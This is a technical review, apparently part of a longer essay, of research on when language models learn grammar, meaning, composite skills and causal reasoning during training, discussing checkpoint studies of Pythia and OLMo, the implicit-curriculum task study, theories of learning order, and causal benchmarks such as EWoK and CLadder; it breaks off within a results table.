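The clearest evidence that meaning comes later concerns phrases like "let alone". *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) studied four of them: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Linguists call these paired-focus constructions because they compare two emphasised items on a scale. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift.

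To test form, the researchers used three changes that make a sentence ungrammatical with these phrases but not with "and". One removes the negative. "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is acceptable, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not.

The meaning test had to rule out a shortcut. A model might favour "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" simply because it is true, whatever sentence came before. The researchers therefore compared each sentence $S$ with a version that used "or" in place of "let alone". For both versions they calculated

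$$\Delta(S)=\log p(\text{easier}\mid S)-\log p(\text{harder}\mid S)$$

where "easier" and "harder" stand for the two possible follow-up sentences. The model passes if $\Delta$ is larger after "let alone" than after "or". Suppose it considers the "easier" sentence three times as probable as the "harder" one after "or", and five times as probable after "let alone". It passes, because "let alone" has shifted its expectations in the right direction. There were about 3,500 such items for each construction, built from four scales, and the researchers balanced the wording so that a preference for a particular word could not decide the result.

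Across 36 finished models, even very small ones did well on form, but models with fewer than about 400 million parameters mostly scored at or below chance on meaning. Some models just above that size scored over 90 percent on both.

Scivetti and colleagues then tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, taken more densely from early training. Early in training, accuracy on form peaked and BLiMP scores levelled off, well before accuracy on meaning rose above chance. Accuracy on meaning then improved gradually, much as the model's score did on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. From one checkpoint to the next, gains in meaning were almost uncorrelated with gains in form or on BLiMP, but they correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on EWoK's questions about physical relations. This suggests that the model was learning something other than more grammar as its accuracy on meaning improved.

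Pythia-12B was also tested on reversed sentences, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which absurdly implies that the huge rock is easier to lift. Its accuracy on these sentences followed a similar course but ended lower. Knowledge of rocks would have led the model to the opposite answer, so it had learned something about the phrase "let alone" itself.

The scoring is lenient because it counts any shift in the right direction, which makes the evidence that models learn meaning late more convincing. But the two tests differ in kind, as Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge, and the one for meaning is probably harder. A model can judge form from the sentence alone, but to judge meaning it has to apply the sentence to a second one and know something about the scale in question. The phrases are also rare, with "let alone" occurring about once in every 350,000 tokens of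 Pythia's training text. Models clearly learn the form of these constructions before their meaning, but the delay may be shorter for more common constructions.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models learn grammar and meaning in ordinary words. It studies checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 3, another openly released model, and reports similar results for GPT-2 and OLMo 2. To test morphology, the part of grammar that covers word forms such as plurals and tenses, it compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect form, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the correct forms began to gain probability over the incorrect ones by about 100 million training tokens, and the gap levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The models ended up favouring the correct forms by a factor of 30 to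 35.

For semantics, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured how closely a model's internal representation of a word at each checkpoint resembled its representation at the end of training. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, morphology levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens and semantics at about 2 trillion. They conclude that morphology both starts and matures earlier than semantics.

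The result for morphology is solid, but the comparison with semantics is much weaker. A representation can keep changing after the model has learned what a word means, and it must match its final state by the end of training whatever the model has learned. Semantics also levelled off roughly a third of the way through training in both Pythia and OLMo 3, although Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo 3 on 5.9 trillion. We would expect this if the measure partly tracks how much training remains. The paired-focus study is better evidence because it tests what a model infers from a sentence.

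### Meaning that comes early

The order reverses with a different test of meaning. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on four kinds of English: speech to children, conversation between adults, a mixture of books and other written material, and Wikipedia. Each training set had only 10 million tokens, which the models went through 20 times. To test verb meaning, they swapped a verb for another of similar frequency, such as "sit" for "try" in "You can sit out here by me". To test grammar, they used subject-verb agreement, as in "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" and the same phrase with "painters".

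Verb choice improved first in all four cases, while agreement was still near chance. After one pass through the speech to children, the model chose the right verb almost 80 percent of the time but scored below 60 percent on agreement. The gap was largest for this kind of text. In the models trained on written English, agreement scores soon caught up.

The verb test, however, requires much less than the "let alone" test. "Sit" fits with "here", "by me" and "stool", and a model can learn such associations without working out what a sentence implies. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within every training sentence, accuracy on verbs in speech to children fell from 93 percent to about 80, so most of the skill can be learned without word order. The agreement test, in contrast, requires the model to ignore a nearby noun and find the real subject.

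The word-statistics phases support the same conclusion, because similarity in meaning between a word and its context influenced predictions in the first phase, before longer word sequences did. Models seem to learn which words belong together very early, before much of grammar, but they learn what a sentence implies later, at least for the constructions that researchers have tested. Orthonormal's "content" could refer to either kind of meaning, so his claim that grammar precedes it is only partly right.

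How the model splits up text also affects how closely words and grammar develop together. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models that read word fragments, as GPT models do, with models that read single characters. Performance on words correlated strongly with performance on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena in the word-fragment models, but much more weakly in the character models.

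### Coherence in very small models

GPT-2's stories often become incoherent within a few sentences. Eldan and Li suspected that this had as much to do with the breadth of its training text as with the model's size. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, they required each one to include a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words. They then trained models of many sizes on these stories.

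Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 50 story openings, many of which broke off in the middle of a sentence. GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The table gives average grades for models with eight layers and for GPT-4's own completions.

| Numbers per token in each layer | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
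| 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Eldan and Li conclude that fairly small models can master grammar, that consistency emerges between widths of 64 and 128, and that creativity keeps improving with size. Grammar also levelled off earlier in training than consistency and creativity. Depth mattered most for consistency. At a width of 768, increasing the layers from one to eight raised the grammar grade from 7.35 to 8.62 and the consistency grade from 7.25 to 9.34. Extra layers probably help a model connect what it is writing to earlier events in the story.

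However, the order depends on which grade counts as a pass. With a pass mark of 8, models pass for consistency at a width of 256 and for grammar only at 512, which contradicts the usual account that grammar comes first. But GPT-4 got only 8.75 for grammar, so an 8 is harder to reach in grammar than in consistency. If the pass mark is 80 percent of GPT-4's grade in each category, models pass for grammar at 128, consistency at 256 and creativity at 512. At 90 percent, they pass for both grammar and consistency at 512, and never for creativity. The evidence that grammar precedes coherence is therefore strongest in the smallest models, where the grades are furthest apart.

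All the grades also come from GPT-4 alone, which helped write the training stories. People might not find a completion consistent even if GPT-4 gave it a high grade for consistency.

The size a model needed depended heavily on its training text. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters scored 6.43 for grammar and 6.04 for consistency on the same openings. The story-trained models with a width of 256 scored higher on both, with fewer than 10 million parameters. The improvement in coherence from one GPT model to the next therefore showed roughly what size a model needed when it also had to learn about everything else on the web, rather than the minimum size for coherence in general.

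## Simple skills before composite ones, and why

Grammar, meaning and coherence are broad abilities, and each depends on many smaller skills. To look for an order among these smaller skills, Liu and colleagues wrote 91 short tasks, many of them trivial for a person, and recorded when models became able to do each one during training. Nobody sorts the training text from easy to hard, so any regular order has to come from the learning process. They hypothesize that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn simple skills before the composite ones built from them, which they call the implicit curriculum.

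This is close to the reasoning behind the 2020 conjecture. If models generally learn composite skills after the component skills, and causal modelling is a component of planning, then they should learn planning after causal modelling.

### Ninety-one tasks

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite. A composite task is a chain of simple ones. In one, the model turns "run" into "running" and then puts it in capitals. In another, it translates "hola" into English and spells the result backwards. The model sees worked examples first, and its answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

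The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from four families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. Liu and colleagues describe nine models, but their main comparison includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the first 300 billion for Pythia. The skills emerged in roughly this order:

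| Skill | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| String operations | Put "b" in capitals | B |
| Fact extraction | Alice gave five apples to Bob. Who received them? | Bob |
| Coreference | Alice told Bob that she would be late. Who is "she"? | Alice |
| Logic | A is true and B is true. Is "A and B" true? | True |
| Simple world knowledge | The capital of Afghanistan | Kabul |
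| Multistep arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |

The boundaries between these groups are loose. For example, simple coreference was among the first skills every model learned. Plurals and verb forms came after the easy string operations and before translation.

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence point in each model. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that their orders were unrelated. With a threshold of 80 percent accuracy, the correlations across 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The lowest was between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia. Two LLM360 models of the same size, Amber and Crystal, had a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber's training text was mostly natural language and Crystal's leaned towards code.

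The agreement depends on using absolute thresholds. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the mean correlation was 0.86. With relative thresholds, which measure each model against its own best score, it fell to about 0.5, and one pair of models had almost no correlation (0.08). Some of the agreement under absolute thresholds also comes from tasks that models never learn. These all go into last place, so two models that both fail to spell words backwards count as agreeing on that task.

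Logic's place in the order is less certain than the rest because three of the logic tasks had only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses has about a 2 percent chance of getting ten or more right, which is enough to pass the 80 percent threshold. If its guesses are independent at each checkpoint, it has about a one in three chance of passing at least once in 20 checkpoints. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required a model to stay above 80 percent for three checkpoints in a row. This makes lucky passes very unlikely, and the mean correlation was still 0.79.

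None of the tasks that Liu and colleagues list tests causal modelling or planning directly. The closest to causal modelling is a question about a trophy that didn't fit in a suitcase "because it was too big", where the model has to work out what "it" refers to. Another task states the rule that the ground gets wet if it rains, so the model only has to apply it. The multistep arithmetic tasks give the steps in order, so the model only has to follow them. In the arithmetic word problems, the model has to work out the steps itself, but these are short multiple-choice questions that also test reading and calculation. The graphs include a task labelled "opplan_solve", which might involve planning, but Liu and colleagues neither define it nor include it in their task lists. Their results therefore bear on the general idea that models learn a skill after its components, and only indirectly on causal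 modelling and planning.

### Do composite tasks wait for their components?

Composite tasks usually emerge no earlier than their simpler components. Liu and colleagues found this order in 54 of the 76 cases they counted (71 percent). In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both.

This figure is hard to interpret because several features of the test favour the expected order. The rule counts ties as successes, and the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so a composite and its component could easily share an emergence point even if the composite came first. Also, 14 of the 38 composite tasks involve spelling something backwards. Accuracy on those usually stayed at zero throughout training, which meant they couldn't emerge before their components.

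All-or-nothing scoring also makes composite skills appear later. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right about 72 percent of the time. With a pass mark of 80 percent, it passes both components but fails the composite. It would need about 89 percent on each step to pass all three. This scoring would produce the expected order even if learning the components did nothing to help the model learn the composite.

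Some of the exceptions may be misleading too. All three cases where a composite came before both its components involve finding a first letter. In the listed examples, the simple version of this task gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions give it a single word, so the composites may have been easier. Other composites, those involving capitals, are harder than their components suggest, because the simple capitals task uses single letters and the composite ones use whole words.

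Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks and may not match how a model solves them. For example, a model asked to give the first letter of a word as a capital could capitalise the whole word and then take the first letter, or it could find the first letter and capitalise only that. They cite Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick, who found that models sometimes compute the intermediate answer and sometimes go straight to the final one. When a model goes straight to the final answer, it is less clear that the simpler skill is a component of the composite one.

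### Predicting a learning curve from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that look similar inside the network follow similar learning curves. For each task, they gave the model many prompts and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. They then averaged the recordings from the prompts that the model answered correctly. This average, called a function vector, is a list of numbers that represents the task. For most models they used the full activity of one layer, and for the largest, a few attention heads that had a strong effect on the answers.

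They then measured how close any two tasks $i$ and $j$ are, using their vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

To predict the learning curve of a composite task $c$, they hid its accuracy scores and used those of the other tasks. At training step $t$, the predicted accuracy is

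$$\hat a_c(t)=k_c^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t$$

where $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at that step, $K$ holds their similarities to one another, and $k_c$ holds their similarities to the hidden task. The number $\lambda$ stops the formula from fitting noise too closely, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Roughly speaking, if the hidden task's nearest neighbours have accuracies of 60 and 70 percent at some checkpoint, the prediction will be somewhere near those. Repeating this for every checkpoint gives a whole curve.

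The predicted curves had roughly the right shape. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves, which would be 1 for a perfect match in shape, averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In one OLMo-2 model, the squared correlation was 0.99 for translating a French word into English and putting it in capitals, but 0.51 for the same task from English to French.

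When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average. For the largest model, the squared correlation improved slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the error rose from 10 points to 24. So the simple tasks predicted when accuracy would rise but not how high it would be. This suggests that composite tasks share a difficulty that doesn't appear in their components, perhaps that of passing the result of one step to the next.

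The method can't forecast a skill that a model hasn't acquired yet, because it builds the vector from correct answers. Many of the hidden tasks also closely resemble others, such as the same translation in lower case. It would be more impressive if function vectors for simple tasks could predict the learning curve of a skill unlike any of them, such as planning.

### How one model learned to find a fact

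Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are too far apart to show how the earliest skills develop. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) looked more closely at one of them, the ability to find a fact stated earlier in the text.

Suppose a model is given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and then asked what Bob eats. It could find the right fact by Bob's name or by its position as the second fact. To find out which, Zhou recorded the network's activity after the question about Alice and after the question about Bob, and took the difference. He then swapped the order of the two facts and repeated the measurement. The difference should stay the same if the network represents the question by name, but point the opposite way if it represents the question by position, because Bob's fact now comes first.

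The cosine between two such differences is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was negative in 14 finished models, so these models look facts up by order of mention. The order is that of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In the three models that Zhou tested on such sentences, the activity matched the second fact at least 96 percent of the time.

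Zhou repeated the tests on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, six of which are shown in the table. The accuracy figures come from lists of four facts, so guessing among the four would score 25 percent. The last column gives the share of the variation in activity between questions that is explained by the order of mention, in the layer where that share is highest.

| Training tokens | Correct answers | Cosine after reversing the facts | Variation explained by order |
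|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1% | 0.98 | 0% |
| 17 billion | 25% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 42 billion | 50% | −0.61 | 52% |
| 210 billion | 67% | −0.74 | 74% |
| 839 billion | 86% | −0.56 | 62% |
| Finished model | 92% | −0.78 | 71% |

At 5 billion tokens, the model's activity seemed to represent the question by name. But the model could hardly answer any questions at that point, so the activity may have reflected little more than which name was in the question. At 17 billion tokens, when accuracy was no better than guessing, order of mention already explained 29 percent of the variation. By 42 billion, the model had switched to representing the question by order of mention, though it still got half the answers wrong.

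An intervention shows that the network uses this information. Using many lists, Zhou computed the average change in activity from a question about the first fact to one about the second. He then added this average to the activity for a question about the first fact in a new list, with new names and foods. If the model answers with the new list's second fact, the added activity must have changed which position it retrieves from. Over all pairs of positions in lists of four, this worked 84 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, a fully trained model from another family, while random changes of the same size almost never worked. In OLMo-2-7B, it worked 25 percent of the time after 42 billion tokens of training and 50 percent after 210 billion, compared with 15 and 9 percent for random changes.

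So part of the mechanism was in place before the model could answer reliably. We would expect this if a composite skill develops after its components, since the model must both find the right fact and read its content to answer. However, the layers where the intervention worked shifted between 42 billion tokens and the end of training, and at two checkpoints its effect fell below Zhou's cut-off in every layer he tested. These results also all come from a single training run.

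### The order of mathematical skills

Teachers have put the skills of school mathematics in order, and that order can serve as an independent guess at which skills should come first. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, from the Common Core, a curriculum that most American states use. For each skill, a program generated problems in symbols and calculated the answers. GPT-4 turned them into word problems and then translated those back into symbols, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answer had changed. In a check by hand, about 98 percent of the remaining word problems were faithful to the symbolic originals.

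Researchers tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B on school math problems. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best on adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, its best skills also included two from first grade, both word problems with numbers up to 20. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 version of the study found that models learn the skills in an order that correlates with the curriculum, even though the training data came in random order.

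The match with the school order is far from exact. Around the middle of training, Pythia began to succeed at a sixth-grade skill, working out powers such as squares and cubes. By the end it had reached 30 percent accuracy on only seven of the 44 skills. Finished models also depart from the school order. The models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 59 percent accuracy on fifth-grade problems but 78 percent on sixth-grade ones. Small squares and cubes may be easy for a language model because it can memorise them, whereas adding fractions requires a procedure.

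Pythia's early scores also understate what it had learned. At first it often just repeated the question, and it did not often give an answer until 57,000 training steps. The learning curves therefore reflect progress both in arithmetic and in answering questions at all.

The finished models provide stronger evidence against a universal order. If every model learned the same skills in the same order, and some had got further than others, the better of two models would be at least as good at everything. Mishra and colleagues found one model ahead on every skill in only 23 percent of pairs. Two small models, Gemma 7B and phi-2, had almost the same overall score, but phi-2 got 90 percent on comparing fractions and Gemma got 19. On a fourth-grade skill with large numbers, Gemma got 94 percent and phi-2 got 22. With only about 110 problems per skill, chance could explain small reversals, but not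 gaps of 70 points.

Liu and colleagues found much more agreement than this. Their tasks are simpler, and they compared models only after next-token training, while most of the models in the mathematics study had been trained further. The order is probably fairly regular for basic skills and more dependent on the training data for specialised ones. If so, a regular order among string operations and coreference is weak evidence that skills as advanced as causal modelling and planning also have one.

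### Skills that save more loss come first

One explanation for the order is the one that Gwern's sketch relied on, that training favours whatever reduces the loss most. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, in which a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, and it learns them in the order that reduces total loss fastest. A skill's place in that order depends on its average saving:

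$$\text{saving per token}=\text{frequency of use}\times\text{bits saved per use}$$

Here is the calculation for a common skill and a rare one, understanding "let alone". The frequency of "let alone" is measured from Pythia's training text. The other inputs are invented.

| | Making verbs agree with subjects | Understanding "let alone" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 1 in 20 tokens | 1 in 350,000 tokens |
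| Bits saved per use | 0.2 | 3 |
| Bits saved per token | 0.01 | 0.0000086 |

Learning agreement reduces the average loss per token over a thousand times as much as learning "let alone", even though it reduces the loss far less at each use. This matters because gradient descent averages gradients over a batch of text. A batch of 2 million tokens, about the size used to train Pythia, would contain 100,000 uses of agreement and about six of "let alone". Of the two skills, agreement therefore causes almost all the change in the parameters until the network has learned it.

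A rare skill can't easily make up for its rarity by saving more bits per use. To match agreement, "let alone" would have to save 3,500 bits each time, but even a model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens loses less than 16 bits per token. Because the possible saving on a single token is limited, while frequencies can differ by a factor of millions, frequency will usually determine the order in which skills are learned.

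The model also predicts how the loss falls as skills accumulate. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and every use of any skill saves the same amount. After the network has learned the $n$ most common skills, the loss it could still remove is

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

in the same units. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is about 0.1 after ten skills and 0.01 after a hundred.

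Liu and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the model. Researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and those they find often do not correspond to any skill a person would recognise. The model also treats skills as independent, so learning one does not affect how hard the next one is to learn.

### Simple functions come first

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham argued in 2025 that saddle-to-saddle dynamics cause this bias in a wide range of network designs. A saddle is a setting of the parameters where the loss is level, like the top of a mountain pass, with lower ground in some directions and higher ground in others. Gradient descent slows near a saddle because the slope is gentle.

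A very small network shows how this puts simple functions first. Its output is the product of two parameters, and the correct output is 1, so the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$$

If both parameters are zero, changing only one leaves the product at zero and the loss unchanged. This point is a saddle. If both parameters start at 0.01 instead, they grow slowly at first because the push on each is proportional to the other. The product gets halfway to 1 after about 4.6 units of training time, where a unit is a fixed number of very small steps.

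If we add a third parameter, so that the product of all three has to equal 1, the network can still reduce its loss by exactly the same amount. But the gradient on each parameter now depends on the product of the other two, which starts at 0.0001. Getting halfway takes about 99 units of time, more than 20 times as long as with two parameters. A network that had to learn both functions would learn the two-parameter one early, spend a long time near a second saddle where only that one works, and then learn the three-parameter one fairly suddenly.

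In this example, "simple" clearly means that fewer parts have to work together, but there is no agreed measure of simplicity for skills in a large language model. Spelling "cat" backwards is easy for a child, but a model that receives "cat" as a single token isn't given its letters. Without an independent measure, researchers may call a skill complex because the model learned it late, which makes the explanation circular. Liu and colleagues also note that much of the theory behind sequential learning comes from simplified settings, so it may not carry over to a large model trained on web text.

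### Composite skills need their components

The remaining explanation is that learning a component makes the composite easier to learn. The three-part network also shows this. If other tasks have already brought two of its parameters to 1, the third gets halfway in about 0.7 units of training time instead of 99. The composite was slow to learn because each part gets only a weak training signal until the others work.

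Mayee Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2023. They say that skill B depends on skill A if training on data for A lets the model learn B from less data. Learning A before B isn't enough to show that B depends on A. They used these dependencies to choose training data for particular skills, mostly in models that had already been pretrained.

Not every theory predicts that composite skills lag behind simple ones. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argued in 2023 that as a model's loss falls, its competence at combinations of skills improves together with its competence at single skills. On this view, a model still needs the component skills, but it need not spend a long time having all of them without being able to combine them.

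### Telling the explanations apart

Models usually learn composite tasks later, which fits all of these explanations. Any text that calls for a composite skill also calls for its components, so the components are at least as common, and learning them probably reduces the loss more. A chain of two steps is also usually more complex than either step. The mathematics results are just as hard to interpret, because the easiest sums are presumably also the most common, and later topics in school build on earlier ones. Researchers can distinguish between the explanations only by changing one factor while keeping the others fixed.

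If models first learn the skills that reduce loss most, they should learn a rare skill earlier when it is made more common, even though the skill is no simpler and its components are unchanged. Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment with rare kinds of sentence mostly supports this, but extra examples did not help with one of the nine, so frequency isn't the only factor. The agreement between Amber and Crystal also fits this explanation a little less well, since different skills should reduce loss on code and on ordinary prose. The basic skills may have been common enough in both.

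Simplicity bias separately predicts that when two skills are equally common, reduce loss equally and share no components, the model should learn the simpler one first. Good evidence on this is hard to find in language models, because skills rarely match in all these ways. Early in training, models learn single-word frequencies before longer sequences, which researchers sometimes cite as evidence, but learning these frequencies also greatly reduces loss, so the loss-saving explanation predicts the same order. The artificial task with sixteen equally difficult rules came closest to a matched test, and there the order changed with the random seed. None of the explanations predicts a fixed order for such rules.

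Only the component explanation predicts that removing text that teaches a component skill will delay the composite skill, even if examples of the composite remain as common as before. It also predicts that teaching the component earlier will lead the model to learn the composite earlier. Liu and colleagues couldn't test these predictions because they observed existing models and did not change their training text.

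If models learn causal modelling before planning, the significance of that order depends on the reason for it. Causal modelling might come first simply because it helps predict more tokens during next-token training, in which case a different collection of text could reverse the order. If planning comes later because it needs more parts of the network to work together, the order would be harder to reverse, but it still wouldn't follow that planning uses causal knowledge. Orthonormal makes that further claim, that causal modelling is a component planning depends on. The direct test would be to train a model on text with little causal information but the usual amount of planning, and see whether planning arrives late.

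## Causal modelling: what it is and when it appears

Researchers need to define causal modelling before they can find out whether planning depends on it. The terminology can be confusing because they call GPT-style models "causal language models", which only means that the models read from left to right. BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, is not a causal language model because it uses the text on both sides. GPT-2 was one from its first training step, before it had learned anything about causes.

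### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) mention ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance, which may rise together because hot weather increases both. With invented numbers, this example can show how the levels differ.

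Suppose half of all summer days are hot. A kiosk sells a lot of ice cream on 80 percent of hot days and 20 percent of cool ones. The pool is crowded on 90 percent of hot days and 10 percent of cool ones. Ice cream sales don't affect whether the pool is crowded.

Association is about what to expect after observing something. If sales are low, the day is probably cool. Hot and cool days are equally common, so a day with low sales is hot with probability 0.2, and the chance of a crowded pool is

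$$P(\text{crowded}\mid\text{low sales})=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$$

Intervention is about what would happen if someone changed something. If the owner closes the kiosk on days picked at random, low sales no longer carry any information about the weather. Pearl writes $do$ for a change of this kind:

$$P(\text{crowded}\mid do(\text{low sales}))=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$$

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, yesterday the kiosk sold a lot of ice cream and the pool was crowded. Would the pool have been crowded if the kiosk had been closed? We keep everything we know about yesterday, change only the kiosk and work out what follows. Closing it would not have changed the weather or anything else that brought people to the pool, so the answer is certainly yes.

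The chance of a crowded pool when ice cream sales are low is therefore 26, 50 or 100 percent, depending on the question. We can calculate only the 26 percent from daily records of sales and attendance. For the other two answers, we also need to know that weather affects both sales and attendance, and that ice cream doesn't draw people to the pool.

### Three abilities with one name

A language model could be good at causal modelling in at least three ways. It could have causal knowledge, which is knowing which events usually cause which, such as that drinking bleach makes people ill. It could be capable of formal causal inference, which is working out causal answers from stated facts or data, even about made-up things. Or it could have an internal model of a situation, meaning that its activity represents the current state of things, such as that a particular glass now contains bleach, and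 the network uses that information to produce the text that follows.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a network that tracks a game board perfectly may know nothing about the effects of bleach. Orthonormal's argument seems to rely most on the internal model, because how a word affects what comes later depends on the particular text. Most tests measure causal knowledge or formal inference instead.

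### Knowing what usually causes what

GPT-3's output shows why it is hard to judge a model's causal knowledge from samples. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests from August 2020. In one, a person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of bleach into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now in hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. In another version, the teaspoon contained grape juice, and GPT-3 wrote, "You are now dead." A story about poisoning might well mention that the drink looks fine and that the victim has a cold. GPT-3 may have continued both prompts as poisoning stories because of such details, without using any knowledge of bleach.

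Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had chosen hard cases and dropped those that a related program answered well, so they call the totals "essentially meaningless".

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, use a better design, which tests the same sentence in two contexts. In one type of item, the contexts might be "Maria dropped the box" ($C_1$) and "Maria lifted the box" ($C_2$). The sentences to judge are then "The box is moving toward the ground" ($T_1$) and "The box is moving away from the ground" ($T_2$). A model gets half a point for each of these that holds:

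$$p(T_1\mid C_1)>p(T_1\mid C_2)\qquad p(T_2\mid C_2)>p(T_2\mid C_1)$$

Guessing scores 50 percent. A model can't raise its score by always preferring the more common sentence, because each comparison keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the context.

The EWoK benchmark has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge. Among 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, the best scored 80 percent, while people scored 95 percent. The models averaged 86 percent on social interactions, their best area, and 62 percent on spatial relations, their worst. Changing only the names and objects in the items shifted some models' scores by up to 7 points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between them and people is weak evidence about current models.

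EWoK also tests more than causal knowledge. The item about the box involves a cause, but others test whether a model can tell left from right, or knows that the person who pays a salary is the boss. A high overall score is evidence of causal knowledge only to the extent that the causal items contribute to it.

### How causal knowledge develops

Checkpoint studies of causal abilities seem to be rare, and the most useful evidence comes from work on "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues also ran EWoK on their Pythia-12B checkpoints, with stricter scoring under which guessing gets 25 percent. The EWoK score rose gradually over training, whereas scores levelled off early on BLiMP, which tests grammar, and COMPS, which tests knowledge of which properties belong to which kinds of thing. The model seems to have learned what things are like before it learned how they behave in a given situation. Two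 smaller models showed a broadly similar but much noisier pattern.

The stricter scoring doesn't explain the difference, because requiring a model to get both comparisons right can delay a curve's rise but can't make a flat curve rise. A more serious limitation is that the curve combines all 11 areas. Causal knowledge could have levelled off early, and the curve would still have risen if spatial knowledge kept improving.

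Checkpoints may also make knowledge appear later than it really does. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models whose training ended at 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and mathematics, probably because the changes to the parameters get smaller towards the end of a completed run, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not yet gone through that stage. If this affects EWoK more than BLiMP, the real delay is shorter than it appears from the curves.

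Ivanova and colleagues compared finished models and found that larger ones did only modestly better on EWoK. Training text mattered too. Phi-1.5, one of the smallest models, beat all the others, and even people, on items about how objects move, and its training relied heavily on text written by other language models. Scale alone therefore doesn't reliably predict when causal knowledge emerges.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

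CLadder is the best-known test of formal causal inference. A program generates a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects), assigns probabilities to it, and turns these into a short description and a yes-or-no question. The ten question types cover all three of Pearl's levels. The program calculates the correct answer from the graph, so researchers can produce new questions whenever they need them.

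In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested models released since 2023. "With reasoning" means the model works through the problem before it answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

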